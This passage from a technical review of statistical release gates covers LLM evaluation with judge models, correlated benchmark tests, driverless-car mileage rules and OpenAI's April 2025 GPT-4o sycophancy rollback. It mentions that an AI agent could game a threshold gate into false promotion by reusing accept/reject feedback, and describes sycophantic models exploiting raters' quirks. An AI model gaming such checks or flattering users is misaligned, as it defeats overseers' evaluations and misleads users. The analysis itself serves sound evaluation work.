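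Each answer passes or fails. To pass, it must clear automatic checks, such as one for leaked personal data, and reach a minimum score from a judge model, a language model that grades the answer. If evidence is missing, the AGO gate never counts the case as a pass, but returns "not evaluable" or sends the case to a person.

For each category, Zeloni and colleagues calculate a posterior for the pass rate from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, as in the TIGA-CUB example. The gate draws samples from these posteriors, weights the categories by size and calculates:

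regression risk = P(new pass rate < old pass rate − 3 points)

The gate blocks the new version if the risk is 0.8 or more and promotes it if the risk is below a review cut-off. Versions in between go to a consultant. The default review cut-off is 0.5, and a stricter "decision-grade" setting lowers it to 0.4.

Suppose there are 25 general questions, 15 specialist ones and 10 critical ones. The old version passes 23, 13 and 8 of them, and the new version passes 21, 12 and 8. The overall pass rate has fallen from 88% to 82%, but the regression risk is only about 64%, because 50 questions give only a rough estimate of either rate. The gate therefore sends the new version to review. It would block the new version only if the pass rate fell by roughly ten points or more.

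### What the simulation found

Zeloni and colleagues simulated test sets of 20 to 200 questions. The old version's true pass rates were 90%, 85% and 80% in the three categories, and the new version's were 5 points lower, the same, or 5 points higher. They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared the decision-grade setting with a naive gate, which promotes the new version if its observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the old one's.

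| Questions | Worse version: naive gate promotes | Worse version: AGO promotes | Worse version: AGO sends to review | Unchanged version: AGO holds back | Better version: AGO promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 41.3% | 47.3% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
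| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

AGO promotes fewer of the worse versions at every size, but with 200 questions it still promotes more than a fifth of them. It also holds back between 23.8% and 48.6% of unchanged versions.

The improvement over the naive gate comes almost entirely from the stricter cut-off. With a flat prior, the regression risk is below 50% roughly when the observed drop is smaller than 3 points, so a cut-off of 0.5 is roughly the naive rule. Zeloni and colleagues report that the default setting, which uses that cut-off, promotes 29.8% to 43.9% of worse versions, slightly more than the naive gate. A naive gate with a 2-point margin would do about as well as the decision-grade setting. By a normal approximation, with 200 questions this gate would promote about 22% of worse versions and hold back about 25% of unchanged ones. The posterior is still useful for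 showing reviewers how uncertain a comparison is, especially in small categories.

The error rates are high because a true drop of 5 points is only 2 points beyond the margin. The naive gate would need about 1,800 questions to promote such a version just 5% of the time. Larger drops are much easier to detect. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with error rates of 5% and 10%. That figure fits a comparison with a known pass rate of 90%. A team that had to estimate both versions' rates would need about 210 runs of each.

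The review verdict creates the same problem as the pause in a clinical pilot. AGO sends over 40% of worse versions to a consultant, and the table does not count the consultant's mistakes. With 200 questions, if consultants wrongly approved one in five of the worse versions they reviewed, the overall false-go rate would rise to 30.5%, above the naive gate's 29.3%.

Zeloni and colleagues do not derive their cut-offs from a loss function, but the cut-offs imply one. If a review always reaches the right answer, promoting a version has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when the regression risk is smaller than the cost of a review divided by the cost of releasing a worse version. A cut-off of 0.4 therefore implies that a review costs 40% as much as a bad release. Zeloni and colleagues contrast a consultant's time with a production incident, which suggests a much lower ratio. With 200 questions,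 a cut-off of 0.1 would promote only about 3% of worse versions but would also hold back about two-thirds of unchanged ones.

The simulation covers only the gate's statistical comparison. Under the paper's formula for a complete run, one failed answer sends the run to review. A system with the old version's pass rates would get through 20 questions without a failure only about 5% of the time. If the firm applies that formula as written, consultants decide almost every case, and the promotion rates in the table show how often they would be advised to promote a system.

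### When the judge model is wrong

The simulation also assumes that every pass and fail is correct. Zeloni and colleagues tested that assumption separately on RAGBench, a public collection of answers labeled for whether each is faithful to its source documents. Two judge models graded the same 1,200 answers. The researchers measured each judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen faithful answer above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

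GPT-4.1-nano, the cheaper judge, scored 0.603, and GPT-4o scored 0.783. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on expert-written questions. GPT-4.1-nano's weakness was not apparent from its output, because the output was always in the right format and included plausible explanations.

An error-prone judge makes two versions look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship:

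judged pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If both are the same for the old and new versions, the judged difference between the versions equals the true difference multiplied by *J*, where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so *J* is 0.6 and a true drop of 5 points looks like a drop of 3 points.

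Three points is exactly AGO's margin. A naive gate that treated this judge's judgments as correct would promote the worse version half the time, and the decision-grade setting would promote it about 40% of the time, however many questions the team added. With a weaker judge, adding questions would make the gate promote the worse version more often, because the calculated probability that the drop was within the margin would rise.

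AUROC does not determine *J*, but a rough conversion is possible if the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers follow bell curves of equal width and the team picks the best threshold:

| Judge and domain | AUROC | How a true 5-point drop would look |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, all domains | 0.603 | 0.7 points |
| GPT-4o, all domains | 0.783 | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4o, best domain | 0.883 | 3.0 points |

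Both judges are old, and newer ones can be much more accurate on clear questions. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) report that an internal review found GPT-5.2 to be 99% accurate at grading legal answers against reference answers with a simple yes-or-no rubric. Accuracy still needs to be measured separately for good and bad answers, because if 95% of the answers are good, a judge can be 99% accurate overall and still pass one bad answer in five.

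Reliability also depends on the task. *MuninAI* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.950 for a small checking model on question answering, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the two other kinds of task in the same benchmark. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares two models on questions that their reference material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 led the other model by 10 points when Haiku itself was the judge, but the lead disappeared when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers. The lead may reflect self-preference, but Mohammadi's data cannot separate that from general leniency.

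The *J* calculation fails if the judge grades one version less accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower because they were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's. A gate that relied on either judge would have approved replacing Gemma with Qwen, and using more questions would only have increased the calculated confidence in that decision.

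Human labels can correct for much of this. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, a team can correct the judged difference by dividing it by *J*. With 50 good and 50 bad answers labelled by people, the team could estimate a *J* of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.08. However, the team needs labelled answers from each version to check that the error rates match. If they differ, the team has to correct each pass rate separately. For a system with a true pass rate of 85%, the same hundred labels would leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points in the corrected rate, which is more than the drop the gate is meant to detect.

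Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's errors when setting the pass threshold. They estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, convert the permitted failure rate into the failure rate the judge would report, and tighten the threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. They also derive when this works better than using the human labels alone. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 10% and a model truly fails 5% of the time. By their formula, a judge that catches 90% of failures is worth using if it wrongly flags 2% of good answers, but not if it flags 5%.

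*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a different correction for company gates. People grade a random subset of the outputs, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from its overall score. The gate then uses the confidence bounds to give a verdict of reject, conditional or scale. AGO does not correct the scores. It requires at least 100 human-labelled cases for full validation in each new domain, and it doesn't let judge scores block a release until the judge has met a set standard. This should catch a judge as poor as GPT-4.1-nano, but a judge can meet such a standard and still give scores that show a 5-point drop as only 3 points.

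### Tests that fail together

Pollanen considers a company that has trained several hundred checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and releases only those that pass at least *r* of *k* tests. Each checkpoint is either acceptable or unacceptable. In the main example, an acceptable checkpoint passes any given test 95% of the time and an unacceptable one 30%.

The gate's sensitivity is the share of acceptable checkpoints that it clears, so one minus the sensitivity is the false-stop rate. (This is separate from the sensitivity of a judge model.) Its precision is the probability that a checkpoint is acceptable, given that the gate cleared it:

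precision = *n*₊*σ* / (*n*₊*σ* + *n*₋*q*)

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable checkpoints, *σ* is the sensitivity, and *q* is the false-go rate, the chance that an unacceptable checkpoint gets through.

Precision is similar to the FDA's probability that a positive conclusion is correct. It depends on the mix of versions tested as well as on the gate. Suppose AGO tests each version on 200 questions, and the versions that are not worse are evenly split between unchanged and better. If a fifth of all versions are worse, 94% of those it promotes are sound. If half are worse, 80% are.

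Pollanen's example has 100 unacceptable checkpoints for every acceptable one. If the tests are independent, eight are enough for 99% precision under a pass-all rule. An unacceptable checkpoint passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

Real tests overlap, however, and a flaw that one benchmark misses may also escape similar ones. Pollanen represents this with a single shared factor. Each checkpoint has a hidden score on each test:

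score = √*ρ* × *θ* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*

The checkpoint passes the test if its score is above a threshold, which is set separately for each class so that acceptable checkpoints pass 95% of the time and unacceptable ones 30%. Both *θ* and *ε* follow a standard normal distribution, but *θ* is the same for all of a checkpoint's tests, while *ε* is drawn again for each test. The correlation *ρ* therefore measures how strongly the tests tend to err on the same checkpoints within a class. For a fixed *θ*, the tests are independent, so the number passed follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over *θ* gives *σ* and *q*.

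For an unacceptable checkpoint, *θ* measures how well its flaw hides from the whole set of tests. At a correlation of 0.5, about 2% of unacceptable checkpoints have a *θ* above 2 and pass any given test about 90% of the time or more. When these outnumber the acceptable checkpoints, a few extra tests do little to remove them:

| Correlation | Tests needed for 99% precision if all must pass | Acceptable checkpoints cleared |
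|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Pollanen proves that, in this model, a gate that requires a checkpoint to pass every test can reach any precision below 100% if enough tests are added, but the share of acceptable checkpoints that pass falls towards zero. The best rule is therefore the most lenient one that still meets the precision target. With 20 independent tests, a checkpoint needs to pass only 15, and the gate clears almost every acceptable checkpoint. If the correlation between tests is 0.1, a checkpoint needs to pass 19, and the gate clears 74% of acceptable ones. At a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives a precision of only 86%.

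Spotify's guardrails keep their false-go limit however the metrics are correlated, because each one protects against a separate harm. Pollanen's tests are all weak indicators of the same underlying quality, and the gate's low error rate depends on combining them. Pollanen warns against using an *r*-of-*k* rule when every requirement is mandatory, because a model could fail one and still pass the gate.

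### A wrong guess about the correlation

In a second example, a team has 500 checkpoints, of which about 10 are acceptable, and 12 tests with the same error rates as before. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2. Even if it requires a checkpoint to pass all 12 tests, precision reaches only 93.7%, short of the 99% target. If the team accepts that and the true correlation is 0.4, the outcome is much worse:

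| | Correlation 0.2, as assumed | Correlation 0.4, the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable checkpoints cleared, on average | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Unacceptable checkpoints cleared, on average | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Precision | 93.7% | 61.6% |

In the REACH simulations, giving the analyst better information about nuisance parameters barely changed the error rates. Here the correlation is a nuisance parameter, and doubling it lowers the gate's precision from about 94% to less than two-thirds. Other mistakes matter less. If the team had the correlation right but only 5 checkpoints were acceptable instead of 10, precision would fall to about 88%.

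If the team noticed that about 11 checkpoints had passed instead of the expected 7, it could easily take this as good news, because a training run with more acceptable checkpoints would produce the same result. Public leaderboards don't show whether the benchmarks' errors are correlated either. Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark and weak ones badly, so benchmarks look correlated even if their errors are independent. To estimate *ρ*, the team has to know which checkpoints are acceptable and measure the correlation separately among the acceptable and unacceptable ones.

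The single factor is a simplification. Pollanen acknowledges that real test sets may have several groups of related tests, each with its own blind spot, and that tests differ in their error rates. A team could calculate precision for a range of correlations, as sponsors do with design priors, but the result would be no more reliable than the range they chose.

### Certifying a gate with labelled models

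Pollanen also gives a method that avoids the correlation model altogether. The team collects checkpoints that it knows to be acceptable or unacceptable, runs them through the gate and counts how many of each pass. Exact binomial limits then give an upper bound *U* on the false-go rate and a lower bound *L* on the sensitivity. With Ω unacceptable checkpoints for each acceptable one, precision is at least:

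*L* / (*L* + Ω × *U*)

The team can compare several gates on the same data if it chooses the shortlist beforehand and divides the permitted error probability among them. For 20 candidate gates and 95% confidence overall, each bound may fail with probability 0.05/40, or 0.125%.

A tight bound requires a very large number of labels. If none of *N* unacceptable checkpoints passes, the upper bound on their pass rate is 1 − 0.00125^(1/*N*), which shrinks only in proportion to 1/*N*. The same is true for any harm too rare to appear in testing. For 99% precision with Ω at 100, the team needs about 221,000 unacceptable checkpoints if *L* is 0.30, and about 682,000 if *L* is 0.097. Even a single gate with a 90% target, the 500-checkpoint team's mix and an *L* of 0.5 needs about 3,250. Checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so they can't be assumed to be independent observations.

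Checking only the checkpoints that the gate clears would take far fewer labels. If 299 independently sampled cleared checkpoints were all acceptable, the team could state with 95% confidence that precision was at least 99%. At about seven cleared checkpoints per training run, collecting that many would take more than 40 runs. The result would also apply only to future runs with a similar mix of good and bad checkpoints, whereas Pollanen's bound can be recalculated for any mix.

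*BRIDGE* (2026) uses this kind of count for a gate on model updates and tests the gate on past clinical data. It compares the accepted updates with reference results, counts the updates that brought no real improvement, and calculates a 95% upper bound on their share of all accepted updates. The guarantee covers the accepted updates as a group, not any particular one.

### Logs and reused tests

A log of past decisions can't supply these error rates unless someone establishes which systems were fit for release. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, records 38 runs of a gate on a marketing assistant during its development. The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed sources cited any. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rollback, but the same gate made the later decisions, so a fault it could not detect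 would not appear in the log. In a separate check on 60 cases, a judge model's verdicts agreed with the gate's only slightly more often than expected by chance. Maiorano attributes this to the gate's checks on speed and routing, which the judge could not see. The paper gives no false-go or false-stop rate.

Teams also tend to reuse the same questions for the next version. The AGO simulation draws new results for every comparison, and Pollanen requires a validation sample that played no part in designing the tests, so neither calculation applies if engineers keep adjusting a system until it passes a fixed set of questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that, for a class of threshold gates with graded scores, a developer or AI agent that sees only whether each proposal was accepted can choose its proposals so that the probability of a false promotion approaches one.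 To keep its published error rate valid for later versions, a company therefore has to use new questions for each version or tighten the gate each time it reuses the old ones.

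## Driverless cars: mileage thresholds and confidence built up in stages

California law sets the stages of a driverless-car rollout, and a company must drive a minimum number of miles before it can apply to enter the next stage. The statistical literature on driverless cars is also more developed than that on language models, because engineers in aviation and nuclear power had already worked for decades on how much a failure-free record proves when the failures that matter are very rare.

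### California's three stages

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Under the sequence described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then tests without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. The minimum distances for the first gate are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, and those for the second are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

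| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | Driverless miles before deployment | Miles before changing a permit's operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-duty | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy-duty commercial | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The vehicle must drive all these miles in autonomous mode on public roads, throughout the range of roads and conditions it is designed for. A manufacturer of heavy-duty vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California.

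The mileage requirement does not include a maximum number of crashes. The company reports its collisions, hard-braking events and system failures, and before deployment it also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The DMV then decides whether to allow deployment. It can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. It can also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed without stopping it altogether.

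The rules do not specify what crash rate makes a car unfit, so no one can calculate this gate's false-go rate. We can still calculate what could be learned from the required miles.

### What 50,000 miles can detect

If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one is e^(−*λm*). For illustration, take a good car that has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and a poor one that has 2:

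| Record required | Good car passes | Poor car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles, no crash | 99% | 90% |
| 500,000 miles, no crash | 90% | 37% |
| 1.5 million miles, no crash | 74% | 5% |
| 2.4 million miles, at most one crash | 92% | 5% |

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore gives almost no evidence about which car the company has built. A test that reliably separates the two needs nearly fifty times the distance, and it must allow one crash so that it doesn't reject too many good cars. If the poor car were only twice as bad as the good one, the test would need about 64 million miles to keep false goes to 5% and false stops to 10%.

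The company learns even less about crashes from miles with a safety driver, because the driver can step in before one happens. More frequent events are more informative. A car that brakes hard once every 1,000 miles would do so about 50 times in 50,000 miles, enough for the company to notice if the rate doubled. But it would also have to know the relationship between hard braking and crashes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject the similar shortcut of predicting safety from the trend in how often human drivers take over.

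Deaths are much rarer than serious crashes. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A car with exactly the human rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality. Strigini (2021) notes that a test fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

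Such a gate would also stop many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe would fail to complete 275 million miles without a fatality 78% of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Before a company starts road tests, it has evidence from simulations, closed tracks and checks on the car's safety systems. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence in the prior. With no deaths in the data, however, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and no one can justify a complete probability curve for death rates this small.

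Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the fatality rate is below this level". Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The company wants 95% confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is no worse than a human driver. The worst prior puts all its weight on two values. It places the 90% at exactly 100 times safer, the highest fatality rate that the belief allows. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, because a car that is barely unacceptable is the hardest to expose. After a number of miles without a death, the confidence is:

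confidence = 0.9 × *g* / (0.9 × *g* + 0.1 × *b*)

Here *g* is the chance that the safe car would have driven those miles without a death, and *b* is the same chance for the unacceptable car. After 69 million miles, *g* is 99% and *b* is 47%, which gives a confidence of 95%. The company needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the assessor had started only 10% confident, the company would need 476 million miles, well over their figure.

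The 47% is also an error rate at a fixed value. A car just worse than a human driver would pass the 69-million-mile gate almost half the time, compared with 5% for the 275-million-mile gate. The shorter test is adequate only if such cars are as rare as the assessor believes. An assessor who was already 95% confident would require no road miles. The method therefore protects against a conveniently shaped prior, but not against a company's overconfidence in its car.

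A single death greatly changes the calculation. Zhao and colleagues then require 3.88 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that a car has less than about 40% of the human fatality rate, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. The difference comes largely from their assumption that no car can do better than one death per quadrillion miles. In the worst case, the safe car is that good, so even one death is strong evidence that the company has not built it. With a limit of one death per trillion miles, the requirement would be about 2.2 billion miles, and no road test could show which limit is right.

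### Keeping each stage small enough

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the chance that a fleet will get through its next stage without a mishap, rather than trying to prove that a car is safe for its whole life. They keep the stage small enough for that chance to be acceptable. If the stage goes well, its record supports a larger one.

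An earlier version of this idea comes from aviation. Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for decades, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that they may be enough to show that a small fleet will be safe for its first six months. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft.

In the simplest version for cars, the assessor has one prior belief, the probability *P* that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the next stage is *k* times as large as all the operation so far. If a faulty car had a chance *s* of getting through the past operation without a mishap, the confidence that the next stage will also be free of mishaps is:

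confidence = (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*^(*k* + 1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*)

No one knows *s*, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. A very dangerous car would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a very rare fault would probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. With *P* at 80% and *k* at 3, confidence is lowest, at just under 90%, when a faulty car had a 61% chance of getting this far without a mishap.

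Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence the assessor needs for stages of different sizes:

| Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the past record adds almost no confidence, so the assessor must start with nearly all the confidence they want to end with. The record adds much more if the next stage is no larger than the past operation.

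Their numerical example uses ordinary road cars, which are too complex for anyone to assume they have no dangerous faults. The assessor is instead 80% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres. For the first 100 car-months this is almost equivalent to having no faults, because at 10,000 kilometres per car each month, a car at that limit has only about a 1% chance of an accident in the whole period. The company accepts a 10% risk of a mishap in each stage, so *k* is 3. (The paper gives the risk as "at most 90%" at one point, which must be a slip.)

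| Month | Cars on the road | Total car-months without a mishap | Further car-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then stops expanding, the 39 car-months allow it to run its nine cars for another 4.3 months.

In the first month, with no past operation, the worst-case risk of a mishap is 20%, twice what the company accepts, so the company needs some other justification for putting the first car on the road. The later stages provide only limited evidence. Thirteen car-months amount to 130,000 kilometres, or about 81,000 miles, and a car that averages one mishap every million kilometres would have an 88% chance of covering that distance without one. The assessor started with 80% confidence, which accounts for most of the final 90%.

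The schedule is more useful as a limit on the harm a company risks while it is still learning how safe its car is, like the harm budget that Li and colleagues developed for software releases. If the prior is right, the chance of a mishap over the whole early rollout is only slightly above 20%, however many stages there are, because a mishap is unlikely unless the car is one of the bad ones.

### Growing fleets and the first mishap

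The calculation measures operation in car-months, but a regulator usually wants to know how long a permit can safely last. With a fleet of constant size and a *k* of 5, one year without a mishap supports another five years. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total car-months grow with the square of time, and the supported period is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time so far. With the same *k*, one year then supports only about another year and a half.

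A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five years of steady production support the next 7.2 years, but only the next 4.5 if the company then quadruples production. A regulator could therefore approve a fleet on good evidence and later find the approval outdated because the company had increased production.

The method also cannot continue after a mishap. Bishop and colleagues accept this for the early stages, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars are acceptably safe, and the researchers say the method needs to be extended to cover that period. The method would suit a language model even less if the model were expected to make occasional serious errors from the start.

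### When the car or the road changes

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A company that changes the software must decide how much weight to give the old record, as with patches after an amber verdict. It must do the same when its cars drive in a new city or season.

Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for the 95% confidence in their earlier example. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no new miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version that the assessor believes is at least as safe as the old one.

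The company needs 170 million miles in the second city, more than it needed in the first, because the assessor began in the first city with 90% confidence that the car was extremely safe and has a weaker belief about the second. California requires only 25,000 miles for a change to a light-duty permit's operating conditions, so almost all of its confidence that the change is harmless must come from the updated safety case.

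A long clean record in the first city can even reduce confidence about the second. The worst-case prior includes a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city but just below standard in the second. As clean miles accumulate in the first city, that possibility becomes more likely relative to the others.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They measure evidence in scenarios (short driving situations) and want to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter.

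The published confidence is 0.844 with 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence. It rises to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios and then levels off. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

The published confidences seem too high for a worst case. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the failure rate is one in 10,000 in both seasons and a 20% chance that the summer rate is just above one in 1,000. With suitable winter rates in the second case, this prior satisfies all the stated conditions. It gives a confidence of only 0.827 without winter evidence. The same kind of check with 1,000 winter scenarios gives 0.847, so the winter record adds about 2 percentage points instead of more than 5. A much longer winter record would reduce confidence, as in the example of the two cities.

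The general result is still useful for a staged rollout. A company can use the miles or conversations from earlier stages, though it can't simply add them all up. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have so far covered only changes in driving conditions, and leave software updates for later work.

### What the log leaves out

Even if nothing changes, the record may lack the detail that the calculation needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards.

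A less detailed log might record four failures without their type. The 95% upper limit on the rate of missed hazards would be about 6 per 100,000 decisions if all four were needless interventions, and about 18 if all four were missed hazards. An assessor who knows only the total cannot tell which limit applies.

Salako and Muhammad find that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing details. This can happen, for example, when the total hides evidence against the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor thought that a good monitor would almost never miss a hazard, two missed hazards should sharply reduce their confidence, but a count of four failures would not show that any of them were missed hazards.

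Classifying the failures is difficult too. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can usually tell from the car's later sensor data whether that was right. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in this step, although they can distort a measured error rate just as a judge model's mistakes can.

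### What an average crash rate can hide

A large fleet can measure its crash rate directly, with little help from a prior. By 2020, Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. That was far short of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. But over 20 million miles, the good car in the earlier example would have about four serious crashes and the poor one about 40, so a company could easily tell them apart if the software stayed the same.

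A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a dangerous fault. Suppose a company's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some drive into closed roads or try to pass police cars holding back traffic. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury-crash count, however dangerous the situation was. A regulator could therefore accept the 80% figure and still be right to keep the cars off freeways.

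The average can also hide poor performance on one type of road. If freeways accounted for 5% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, and the company's cars were no safer than humans there, an 84% reduction on all other roads would still produce an 80% reduction overall.

More miles of the same kind would make the 80% more precise without correcting either problem. A gate for freeway driving would need a separate endpoint for closures and police stops. Some of the data may come from California's new rules, which let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV. The company would also have to count encounters instead of miles. A car that mishandles one closure in twenty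 would handle 59 in a row correctly only 5% of the time, if the closures differed enough to count as separate tests.

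## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the stage reviews used now

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had done well in the company's release tests, but none of them measured its main fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within a week, with enough detail to analyse the release decision as a gate.

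### What OpenAI tested and what it released

OpenAI adjusts its chat models with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

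Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions instead of live users, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

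The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

Expert testers also spent time talking to each new model. Some disliked the update's change in tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to hold back an update with good test results, and it released the update because the test users liked it.

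The update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

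### What an expected-loss rule would have changed

The update passed on the endpoints OpenAI measured, but OpenAI had not measured the endpoint that mattered, and it gave the testers' doubts no fixed weight in the decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule OpenAI's own testers.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit its raters' quirks so that its responses look better without being better. Flattery can therefore raise approval. OpenAI also judged the update by the same kind of ratings it had used to train it, so a good result was partly a sign that the training had worked as designed.

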